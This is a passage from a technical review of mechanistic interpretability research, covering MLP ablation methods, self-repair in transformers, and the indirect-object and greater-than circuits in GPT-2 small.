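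The relative size of the MLP effects also depended on the choice of score. With swaps, Zhang and Nanda found that the effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference.

### MLP layers and neurons in newer models

Most of these comparisons used GPT-2 models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared zero and mean ablation in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions. For each task, they selected the attention heads and MLP layers with the highest importance scores and ablated them together. For mean ablation, they took the mean over corrupted prompts.

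Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy lost under zero ablation had a correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy lost under mean ablation, for both of the scoring methods used to select the components.

This agreement is weak evidence about the effect of ablating a single MLP layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the top tenth of components for a typical prompt contained between 20 and 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers, depending on the task. Ablating that many layers at once will probably severely impair a model, whatever values replace their outputs.

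Li and Subramani also ablated sets of individual MLP neurons, where the correlations were lower, at 0.86 and 0.80. They measured a set's importance as the extra accuracy lost compared with ablating random neurons, divided by the model's original accuracy. With one of the scoring methods, this measure fell in the two Llama models from 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

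Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared ablations that replace neuron activations with counterfactual activations, means or zeros in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they ablated the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most for one task and then tested the model on another. With counterfactual activations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when both tasks came from the same domain, such as language or formal reasoning, and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. They report similar results with means and zeros.

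The methods can give different results on individual prompts even when their averages are similar. In the worked example, mean ablation removed the signal $s$ and left a logit difference of 1, so the model would still have answered correctly. Counterfactual ablation reversed the signal, which reduced the logit difference to 0, and any stronger signal would have made the model answer incorrectly.

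Zero and mean ablation should give similar results wherever the mean activation is close to zero, which seems to be the case in many newer models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on individual units that matter for grammar. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the performance drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999, and average activations were around 0.0001 or less. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and lowest, at 0.541, in GPT-2, where average activations were often well away from zero. Unfortunately, many of the best-known circuits come from GPT-2.

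### Why the effects of single layers do not add up

The losses from ablating each MLP layer in turn don't generally add up to the MLPs' total contribution, because a later neuron can combine the outputs of two MLPs, such as $p=1$ and $q=1$.

Suppose the neuron needs both MLPs. For example, it might output $p+q-1$ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its normal output is 1. Zeroing either MLP or both reduces the output by 1, so the two individual losses add up to twice the joint loss.

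Suppose two MLPs contribute p and q to a neuron that outputs p + q up to a maximum of 1, and either contribution is enough to reach that maximum. Zeroing one MLP doesn't change the output, but zeroing both lowers it by 1. The losses from zeroing each MLP separately add up to 0, so each layer looks useless on its own.

Restoring a layer can also give the opposite impression of its importance from removing it. If we start with both MLPs at zero and restore one, the neuron that needs both doesn't recover at all, while the neuron that needs only one recovers completely.

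When layers act through one another, as MLPs 8 to 10 do in the year task, adding up their separate ablation losses counts some effects twice. Later layers may also compensate for an ablated layer, so that the loss understates its contribution.

Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL by comparing the effect of restoring several neighbouring MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. When they corrupted the prompt with noise and used probability as the score, the peak joint effect was 1.40 times the peak summed effect for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that a group of layers may do something together that none of them can do alone. Restoring a whole group also stops corrupted information from passing between its layers. If we restore only layer 15, layer 16 still receives some corrupted information.

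Some of this excess could come from the choice of score. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and two layers each add 2 to a logit difference that starts at −4. The probability of the right answer rises from 1.8% to 11.9% with one layer and to 50% with both. Each layer alone adds about 10 percentage points and the two together add 48, even though their effects on the logit difference are additive. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly for this reason. But the score probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found joint peaks at least 20% higher across the scores and corruption methods they tried.

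So if ablating each of a model's MLP layers separately costs little, it doesn't follow that a circuit analysis can ignore all of them.

### Is zero a fair reference value?

The usual objection to zero ablation is that it puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. The MLP in the worked example writes 4 or 6, never 0, and later layers were trained on those values. Any damage might therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of anything useful. Li and Subramani call zero "an arbitrary value to the model", although they used it for their main experiments. Zhang and Nanda extend their concern about noise to any ablation that gives later layers unfamiliar inputs.

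The objection to averages is that they hide whatever an MLP contributes equally on every prompt. In the worked example, the right answer wins only because of the constant 5, since the signal alone would give a logit difference of $1-4=-3$. Mean and counterfactual ablation both leave that 5 in place. Optimal ablation can too, so a layer that wrote the same essential vector on every prompt in $D$ would have an optimal loss of zero.

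A layer whose output is constant on $D$ does little computation there, since a single fixed vector could replace it. But if the layer writes something else on other text, it has to distinguish between kinds of prompt, and an analysis that averages over one task will miss this.

The argument about unfamiliar states applies beyond zero ablation. Li and Janson point out that a model's activations nearly determine one another, so almost any replacement creates a combination that the model has never produced. Feeding MLP 10 the wrong year's activations does this too, even though both sets of activations are normal by themselves. The severity of the problem depends on how badly later layers respond, which can vary from one component to another.

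*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) studied neurons in reward models, which score other models' answers. It used zero ablation because mean ablation gave more variable results across the models. Stability is a practical advantage, but a method with a consistent bias would also give stable results.

Zero ablation is easiest to defend in a model trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training. Li and Janson note that such a model learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is providing no information. But dropout also encourages the model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes any single one look less important.

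I think researchers should report both zero and mean ablation for an MLP, and state which distribution they used to compute the mean. In the worked example, the two losses differ by $6-1=5$, which is exactly the constant. In a real model the difference is only a rough guide because later layers aren't linear, but a large one suggests that the layer may be doing something on every prompt that mean ablation misses. For testing how the model chooses between two particular answers, a counterfactual is usually better.

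## Indirect object identification: a circuit of heads with every MLP left running

Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They focused on heads because only heads can move a name from the start of the sentence to the end. With all twelve MLPs still running, the 26 heads keep 87% of the model's performance on this task.

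### How the heads find the right name

Together, the heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. In the sentence above, this takes four steps. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.)

1. At "went", two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) add the information that the token before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend to the first "John". Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) attend to "went", which they find through the previous-token heads' output. Both groups write information about where the first "John" stands.
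3. At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, with S for "subject") attend mostly to the second "John" and copy this signal to the last position.
4. Three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), also at "to", use the signal to decide where to attend. They put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name and copy it to the output.

That accounts for 16 heads. Two more are negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10), which lower the logit of the name they attend to. The last eight are backup name movers, which take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers.

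The S-inhibition signal has two parts: which token to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered prompts. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name came out at roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 if the position part is the original and −1 if it points to the other name, and $t$ is 1 for the original token, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the token. Inverting the position alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John".

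This list of parts contains no MLPs, but some of the evidence for it depends on the first MLP. To show that name movers copy any name they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP, then applied each head's weights. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time.

### What the 87% measures

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by ablating every other head, along with the circuit's own heads at positions where they have no role. This left only 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position intact. They replaced each ablated output with its mean over prompts that use the same template but three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". A mean over the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

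The full model's logit difference averaged 3.56. The circuit's was 0.46 lower, at 3.10, which is 87% of the original.

During the test, the MLPs computed new outputs from whatever the remaining heads and the averages had put into the residual stream. If an MLP turns one head's signal into something a later head can use, the 87% attributed to the heads includes that step. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by the connections between components but tested it by ablating whole components. Each head in the circuit could therefore still read the output of every MLP before it. The paper found faithfulness scores to be "highly sensitive" to such choices.

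Anything that raises "Mary" and "John" equally cancels out in the logit difference, so the 87% also doesn't measure how GPT-2 small determines that a name is likely to come next. The model must do this as part of the task, since it gives the right name an average probability of 49%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, used a stricter score, counting an answer as correct only if the first word GPT-2 small generated was the right name. The model got 79.7% of 300 prompts right, whereas in Wang and colleagues' data it ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. It failed on 93.3% of prompts when the object was "the keys", compared with 7.5% for the other objects. The four steps above don't involve the object, so something outside them makes a large difference. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for the cause in the residual stream entering layer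 8, which combines the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. Removing the feature that best tracked failure did not help.

### Knocking out the MLPs

Wang and colleagues did ablate the MLPs in an appendix, using the same kind of averages:

| Ablated | Average logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.56 |
| All heads outside the circuit | 3.10 |
| Any one of MLPs 1 to 11 | Little change |
| MLP 0 | Negative, similar to the next row |
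| MLPs 1 to 11 together | −1.1 |

At a logit difference of −1.1, the wrong name is about three times as probable as the right one. The drop of 4.66 is ten times the drop from ablating all the heads outside the circuit.

Someone who judged the MLPs by ablating them one at a time would keep MLP 0, which researchers often treat as part of the embedding, and discard the other eleven, but the model could then no longer do the task. Single ablations can't show whether the later layers each contribute a little (an average loss of 0.42 per layer, or 12% of the model's logit difference, would add up to the whole drop) or are redundant. Ablating the MLPs in pairs and then in larger groups would help to tell these cases apart, because redundant layers would show almost no loss until all of them were ablated.

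### Two readings of the −1.1

One reading is that the later MLPs perform computation for this task that the circuit omits. The ablation replaced each MLP's output with an average, so it removed only the part that varies with the names and other details of the prompt. An MLP might, for example, help turn the fact that "John" has occurred before into the position signal that the S-inhibition heads copy.

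Alternatively, the ablation may have broken the general conditions the heads need to work. Replacing eleven layers at once, at every token position, puts the residual stream in an unusual state, and the normalisation before each layer rescales what is left. The S-inhibition heads might receive the right information and still fail to use it. If so, the same ablation would also ruin performance on many other tasks, and we can infer little about indirect object identification from the −1.1.

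The average logit difference of −1.1 means that the model systematically favours the repeated name. Wang and colleagues drew the names at random, so a model that no longer distinguished between the two names' roles would average about zero. Some copying of names probably survived, while the step that rules out the repeated name failed. Inverting the position signal with every MLP running gave almost the same value (−0.99), although this could be a coincidence. These results count against a complete breakdown, but they don't show whether the MLPs help to compute the signal or only keep the residual stream in a state that the heads can read.

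Another possibility is that MLPs enrich the representation of "Mary" in any sentence that contains the name. The averages would remove this enrichment because it varies with the name, even though it isn't specific to indirect objects. A full explanation of the model's answer would have to include it, but an explanation of how the model chooses between two names might reasonably assume it.

### Swapping only the name-specific information

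Researchers could separate the two readings by replacing the outputs of MLPs 1 to 11 with their outputs on another prompt, rather than with their average outputs. In the main test, the other prompt would differ only in which name is repeated ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"). A control would keep the names and change the place and the object.

If the control also ruined performance, the general conditions would be the more likely explanation. If only the main test lowered or reversed the logit difference, the MLPs would have to carry information about which name to choose. If neither swap hurt performance much, the −1.1 would mostly reflect the unusual state that the averages created. The control should change the MLPs' outputs by about as much as the main test does, or it would be too easy to pass.

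Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, ran a similar test on a single layer, MLP 8, which comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. They swapped its activations at the last token between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. The swap raised the logit difference by 8% on average and never made the model choose the wrong name. Swapping the whole residual stream at that point lowered the logit difference by 123.6% and changed the answer in 54.8% of cases. The position signal was therefore present at the last token, but MLP 8 didn't carry it. This is good evidence for leaving MLP 8 out of step 4, though the test didn't cover the other MLPs or earlier token positions.

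The same experiments show how a search can wrongly add an MLP to a circuit. Makelov and colleagues optimised a single direction in MLP 8's neuron activations to change which name the model predicted. Swapping only that direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, though swapping the entire activation had not lowered it.

Their small example shows how this can happen. A network turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output normally depends only on $h_3$, because $h_1$ has a weight of 0 and $h_2$ is always 0. For the input 1, the hidden values are $(1,0,1)$. Replacing their component along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally with the component from the input 3 gives $(2,1,1)$, and the output becomes $2+1=3$. The swap has used a difference in $h_1$, which normally has no effect on the output, to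 make $h_2$ nonzero.

This is possible in MLP 8 because $W_{out}$ maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so changes to the neuron activations along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the layer's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, the direction's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.

### Later circuits that include MLPs

Automated searches since 2023 have included MLPs as nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which goes through connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. The paper also represented Wang and colleagues' circuit as a graph of heads and MLPs with 1,041 connections. That graph reached a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the full model's 4.11.

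Researchers often left the MLPs out again when they scored such searches. For this task, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) compared its predictions with the heads that Wang and colleagues had found, because those were the established answer. Correctly finding an important MLP would not raise a method's score on such a benchmark. Counts of heads also leave out any MLP computation that the heads rely on. By the measure in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), three heads are enough for the task in GPT-2 small, and two are enough in each of five models of the same design trained from other random seeds.

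Tests that cut connections are stricter, because an MLP receives information about the original prompt only through the connections that remain. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) ran several circuit searches on GPT-2 small, replacing each cut connection's value with its value from a prompt that has a different right answer. ACDC needed 211 of about 32,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 0.90, measured on the whole next-token distribution. A method that ranks connections by gradients needed 1,000 to 1,500 to reach 0.91.

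This result bears on the −1.1. The graph has 3,402 connections into or out of an MLP. Even if all 211 connections in the circuit were among them, at least 94% of the MLPs' connections carried values from the wrong prompt, yet the model's predictions stayed fairly close to the original. At this level of faithfulness and on Khadka's 20 pairs of prompts, any name-specific work the MLPs do must therefore rely on a small share of their connections. Cutting whichever MLP connections are in the circuit would show how much the task depends on them.

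Higher faithfulness targets can require many more connections. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found that a standard fine-tuned model with 144 heads and 12 MLPs needed 4,000 connections for 90% faithfulness and 16,000, about half the graph, for 95%. An adversarially trained version needed 1,000 and 2,000, respectively.

For the much larger GPT-2 XL, the search in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) kept MLPs 0 to 5, 7, 9, 16 and 18 from the first 19 layers. It kept 91% of the neurons in MLP 0 and between 36% and 51% in each of the other nine. Across these 19 layers, about a quarter of all MLP neurons survived, compared with about a tenth of the heads. Survival shows that the search found no way to remove a component within its limits, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect for each layer.

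In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) replaced every MLP in GPT-2 small with a transcoder and traced which sparse features contributed to the answer. The heads involved largely matched the known ones. But the features differed completely between "When John and Mary went" and "When Mary and John went", although the answer is "Mary" in both cases and the four steps above describe both in the same way. In the first sentence, a feature marks "Mary" as the name after "and". In the second, a different feature marks her as someone the text is likely to be about.

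The transcoders captured 94% of the variance in MLP 0's output but only about 73% in several middle layers. Ge and colleagues removed the remainder before tracing the circuit, so their account includes only the MLP features that the transcoders captured.

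## Self-repair: why removing an MLP can misstate what it does

Ablating any one of MLPs 1 to 11 in GPT-2 small made little difference to its choice between "Mary" and "John", but ablating all eleven together reversed that choice. One possible reason is self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one by changing their output.

Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect on the logit of the right answer with the loss, which is how far that logit falls when they ablate the component:

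$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{loss}.$$

Suppose an MLP has a direct effect of 2.0, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6. Later parts of the model must have made up the other 1.4. (This assumes that the replacement output adds nothing to the logit, which is roughly true if it comes from an unrelated prompt.)

The 1.4 is a net figure. If one later component relied on the MLP and contributed 0.5 less without it, the others must have made up 1.9. The same 1.4 can also come from two quite different mechanisms:

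| Mechanism | MLP's direct effect | Later component, intact model | Later component, after ablation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | +1.4 | 0.6 |
| Erasure | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

If another component acts as a backup, compensating only when the MLP is removed, then the MLP supplied 2.0 in the intact model and the loss from removing it understates its contribution. But if a later component was already cancelling 1.4 of the MLP's output in the intact model, the direct effect overstates the MLP's net contribution and the loss is about right.

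### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues observed self-repair when they ablated all three name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads with a direct effect and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Two others had copied both names equally, and the last two had copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

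Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found a somewhat larger drop, from 2.57 to 2.29 (11%). Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a much larger model, a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated whole attention or MLP layers by replacing their outputs with those from other prompts. They tracked the logit of the intact model's most likely token.

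For most layers and prompts, the loss was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, since an ablation also removes information that later layers use. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after each ablation. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs also lowered the top token's logit less than they had before the ablation. Both mechanisms in the table above therefore occurred in the same model.

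When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the same proportion as in the worked example. More of the repair came from later attention layers after early ablations and from MLPs after late ones. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less, and a straight line relating the ablated layer's direct effect to the response accounted for 92% of the variance. The small losses at layer 23 therefore probably reflect attention's contribution there better than the direct effects do.

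### Normalisation and erasing neurons

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text in GPT-2 small and medium, Llama-7B and several Pythia models. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

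Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which involves no head or neuron. This step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

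where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 16, of which the head supplies 2, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the remaining 14 becomes 14.28. The loss is then 1.72 instead of 2. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They clipped each token's figure to between 0% and 100%, and they treat the result as a rough indication. They also quote 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restored 70% of the direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 43% of the repair. Normalisation should matter less for the logit difference, because the rescaling multiplies only the gap between the two answers. A 2%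 increase in GPT-2 small's gap of 3.56 between the two names would add 0.07.

MLP neurons also contributed to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head before the final MLP layer and ranked that layer's neurons by how much each compensated for the ablation. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 restored 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The top neurons usually had a negative direct effect that became less negative after the ablation, which is the erasure mechanism. The top neurons varied between tokens. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. About 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed slightly, and many of these changes cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda decided against giving a single figure for the neurons' share of the repair because small changes to the experiment could alter it.

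### When the ablated component is an MLP

There is less evidence about what happens after an MLP is ablated. Rushing and Nanda ablated only attention heads. McGrath and colleagues also ablated MLP layers, but their figures of 70% and 92% are for attention layers.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single fact. In each model, they found that replacing the activations of one or two MLP neurons with their values on the paired statement removed between 53% and 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

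Ahmad and colleagues then moved these neurons' activations in steps from the original value to the paired one, and measured how 81 later neurons and other directions responded. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the intervention, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the ablated signal. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributed 5.7 against the correct verdict in the intact model. That contribution shrank as the signal weakened, and became 8.7 in favor of the verdict when the researchers pushed the signal far enough the other way.

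They conclude that self-repair is the removal of opposition that was already present in the intact model, as in the erasure row of the table. This fits their examples well, but I'm less convinced that it explains the backup name movers. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line with a negative slope. A backup that contributes nothing in the intact model and steadily more as the name movers' signal weakens would also produce such a line. The line only rules out a backup that stays off until the signal falls below some threshold. The figure of 52 is also weak evidence about MLPs in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 directions for their association with words such as "true" and "lie".

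Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than the estimate for attention heads. One possible reason is that deleting an activation often shortens the residual stream vector, whereas swapping it for its opposite may not.

Later layers partly cancel earlier ones even when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, counting each layer's attention and MLP together. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. At that average, if both layers' outputs are equally long, the next layer removes about a fifth of what the previous one wrote. They also found the pattern in both attention and MLPs, and when they changed the strength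 of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction.

Ablating an MLP in these models would therefore tend to remove some of the next layer's correction along with the MLP's output. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain why ablating single MLPs had so little effect on the indirect-object task.

### When MLPs do the repairing

Self-repair can also make a circuit of heads look better than it is, if the test leaves the MLPs running. Suppose the heads in a circuit add 3.0 to the logit difference, the other heads add 2.0 and an MLP subtracts 1.5, for a total of 3.5. When researchers ablate the other heads, the MLP subtracts only 0.5. The logit difference is then 2.5, so the circuit's faithfulness is 71%. If the MLP had still subtracted 1.5, faithfulness would have been 43%.

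Both scores have some validity. If the MLP was cancelling part of what the other heads wrote, it makes sense that it stops once those heads are removed. But then the MLP is part of why those heads matter so little in the intact model, and an account that names only heads omits this.

Wang and colleagues measured 87% for their 26 heads with every MLP running, so that figure could include this kind of compensation by the MLPs. The Chinchilla results show that MLPs can respond strongly, at least in another model. Researchers could check by comparing each MLP's direct effect on the logit difference in the full model with its effect in the circuit test. Any increase in the circuit test would show how much the MLPs had made up for the missing heads.

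Wang and colleagues also looked for backups only among attention heads, as did Gong and colleagues, so neither search would have listed an MLP that replaced some of the lost computation.

### What the remedies get wrong

The simplest remedy is to measure the direct effect, which requires no ablation and so triggers no repair. For MLPs this is often a poor measure, because it ignores everything they do through later components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The direct effect also counts in full any MLP output that a later layer erases.

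Researchers can instead freeze later components at their original outputs while they ablate the MLP. This stops the repair, but it also stops those components from losing the information that the MLP gave them. Freezing everything after the MLP, including the normalisation factor, gives the direct effect again. To freeze only some components, researchers must decide which responses count as repair and which are part of the normal computation. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the normalisation factor, which seems a sensible minimum, but this doesn't prevent repair by heads and neurons.

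Joint ablation is better at finding backups. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers already removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A randomly chosen backup name mover outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The 94% figure fell to 40% when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so general damage alone doesn't explain the result.

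However, this method requires a known set of components to start from, and it shows what a damaged model can do, which may differ from how computation is distributed in the intact model. Removing many components can also break conditions that the rest of the model depends on, which is one possible explanation for the reversal after ablating MLPs 1 to 11. Testing every combination of those eleven layers would take little compute, since there are only 2,048.

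### Is dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, which gives a model a reason to develop spare parts.

Dropout can't fully explain self-repair, because the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without any form of dropout and still repaired itself. An informal forum report about GPT-Neo, which the participants believed had also been trained without dropout, suggests the same. On repeated random tokens, four heads in layer 6 attended like induction heads. Ablating three of them improved the model's predictions, while ablating the fourth made the predictions worse. But once the fourth was ablated, ablating the other three also made predictions worse, so their role in the model seems to have changed. The commenter had the impression that compensation still occurs without dropout, but to a lesser extent. This is one person's observation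 of one model, and much weaker evidence than the Chinchilla experiments.

Dropout may still affect how much repair there is and what kind. Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between neighbouring layers in two model families, GPT-2 and Phi. Both have dropout in their design, which they suggest as a possible reason. Learning to cancel the previous layer's output may help less when dropout makes that output unreliable. If so, dropout could encourage backups while discouraging erasure. But these model families differ in many other ways, so a fair test would train the same model with and without dropout.

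Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and many layers act to reduce whatever error remains in it. If ablating a head leaves its job undone, a later head that can do the same job will do it. In support, they report that the backup name movers start to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, so the hypothesis probably doesn't apply to every component. No one has run a comparable test on MLPs.

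## Greater-than in GPT-2 small: heads carry the year, MLPs make the comparison

Unlike the indirect-object task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" requires more than copying. Hanna and colleagues searched for a circuit among both heads and MLPs, so their results show what an analysis of the heads alone would leave out.

### The task and its score

Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 prompts from this template, using 120 nouns such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". GPT-2 encodes some years, including 1700 and those of the 20th century, as a single token, so it would never have learned to predict "00" after "17". They therefore used only years that split into two tokens, with the last two digits from 02 to 98.

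If $YY$ is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the ending $y$, the main score is

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y .$$

GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%, so it gave the valid endings between 82% and 91% of its probability, depending on how much went to tokens other than two-digit numbers. Its most likely ending was valid on every prompt. The probabilities fell again for endings 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because the model has learned roughly how long wars and pilgrimages last.

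A model that always answered "99" would also score close to 100%, so Hanna and colleagues added a second measure, the probability of the year just after the start year minus the probability of the year just before it. This difference averaged 6.0%, which confirms that the predictions depend on the start year.

Path patching used inputs with the start year changed to 1701. Every ending from 02 to 99 is then valid, so these inputs give a component no basis for favoring 40 over 20, whereas a start year of 1732 does.

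### Following the year through the model

Hanna and colleagues first patched the direct path from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the logits, one at a time. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9) mattered most. They then worked backwards, patching the paths from earlier components into each of these MLPs:

- MLP 11 relied mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
- MLP 10 relied mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
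- MLP 9 relied on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
- MLP 8 relied on six heads in layers 5 to 8 (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11).

At the end of the prompt, these heads attend to the last two digits of the start year. To see what they write there, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix. This technique, known as the logit lens, shows which tokens an output would favour if it went straight to the logits. Of all tokens, the heads raised the start year's own last two digits the most, such as "32" when the war began in 1732.

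The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 look quite different. They raise the years after the start year and not the earlier ones. MLP 11 does something similar but mainly raises the first 50 or so years after the start. MLP 8's output shows no such pattern, and its effect comes mostly through the later MLPs. Hanna and colleagues measured this by patching direct and indirect paths in separate tests:

| Layer | Drop when the direct path to the logits is patched | Drop when the paths through later MLPs are patched |
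|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can only act directly.

The logit lens ignores the final normalisation step, which could distort its results. Hanna and colleagues therefore also recorded how the logits changed when they patched the direct paths, and found the same patterns at different magnitudes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) later traced the inputs of MLP 10's features back through head 9.1.

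The heads bring 32 to the last position, and MLPs 9 to 11 turn it into a preference for 33 and above. The first step also involves MLPs. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues traced the information that the heads copy from the position of "32" mostly to MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, with MLP 0 depending mainly on the token embeddings. The extended circuit contains eight of the model's twelve MLPs, and what the four early ones do to the number remains unexplained.

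### Testing the circuit

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the "1701" prompt to every path outside it. This test is much stricter than the one used for the indirect-object circuit, because the MLPs received information about 1732 only from within the circuit.

The circuit scored 72.7%. Hanna and colleagues report this as 89.5% of the original score, although dividing the rounded scores gives 89.0%. The extended circuit with the early MLPs scored 71.5%. In both tests, the boundary between invalid and valid years was sharper than in the intact model.

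They also ran the reverse test, giving the circuit the "1701" prompt and everything else the normal one. The score fell to −36.6%. A model that spread its probability evenly over all two-digit numbers would score about zero, so the corrupted circuit must have pushed the model towards wrong answers. This makes sense if the circuit favoured years soon after 1701, since most of the start years are later than those.

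Other circuits of similar size performed very badly if they shared no heads or no MLPs with the original. Among circuits that kept a path from the input to the logits, each additional shared component improved performance, and MLPs improved it the most.

Automated searches have since reached higher scores. *EAP-GP* (2025) reports normalised faithfulness of about 93% to 99% on this task in GPT-2 small, depending on the method. These searches find which connections matter, but they don't explain what the connected MLPs compute.

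### Why one neuron isn't enough

A neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Leaving aside the final normalisation, its direct contribution to the logit of ending $y$ is therefore

$$a(YY)\, u_y$$

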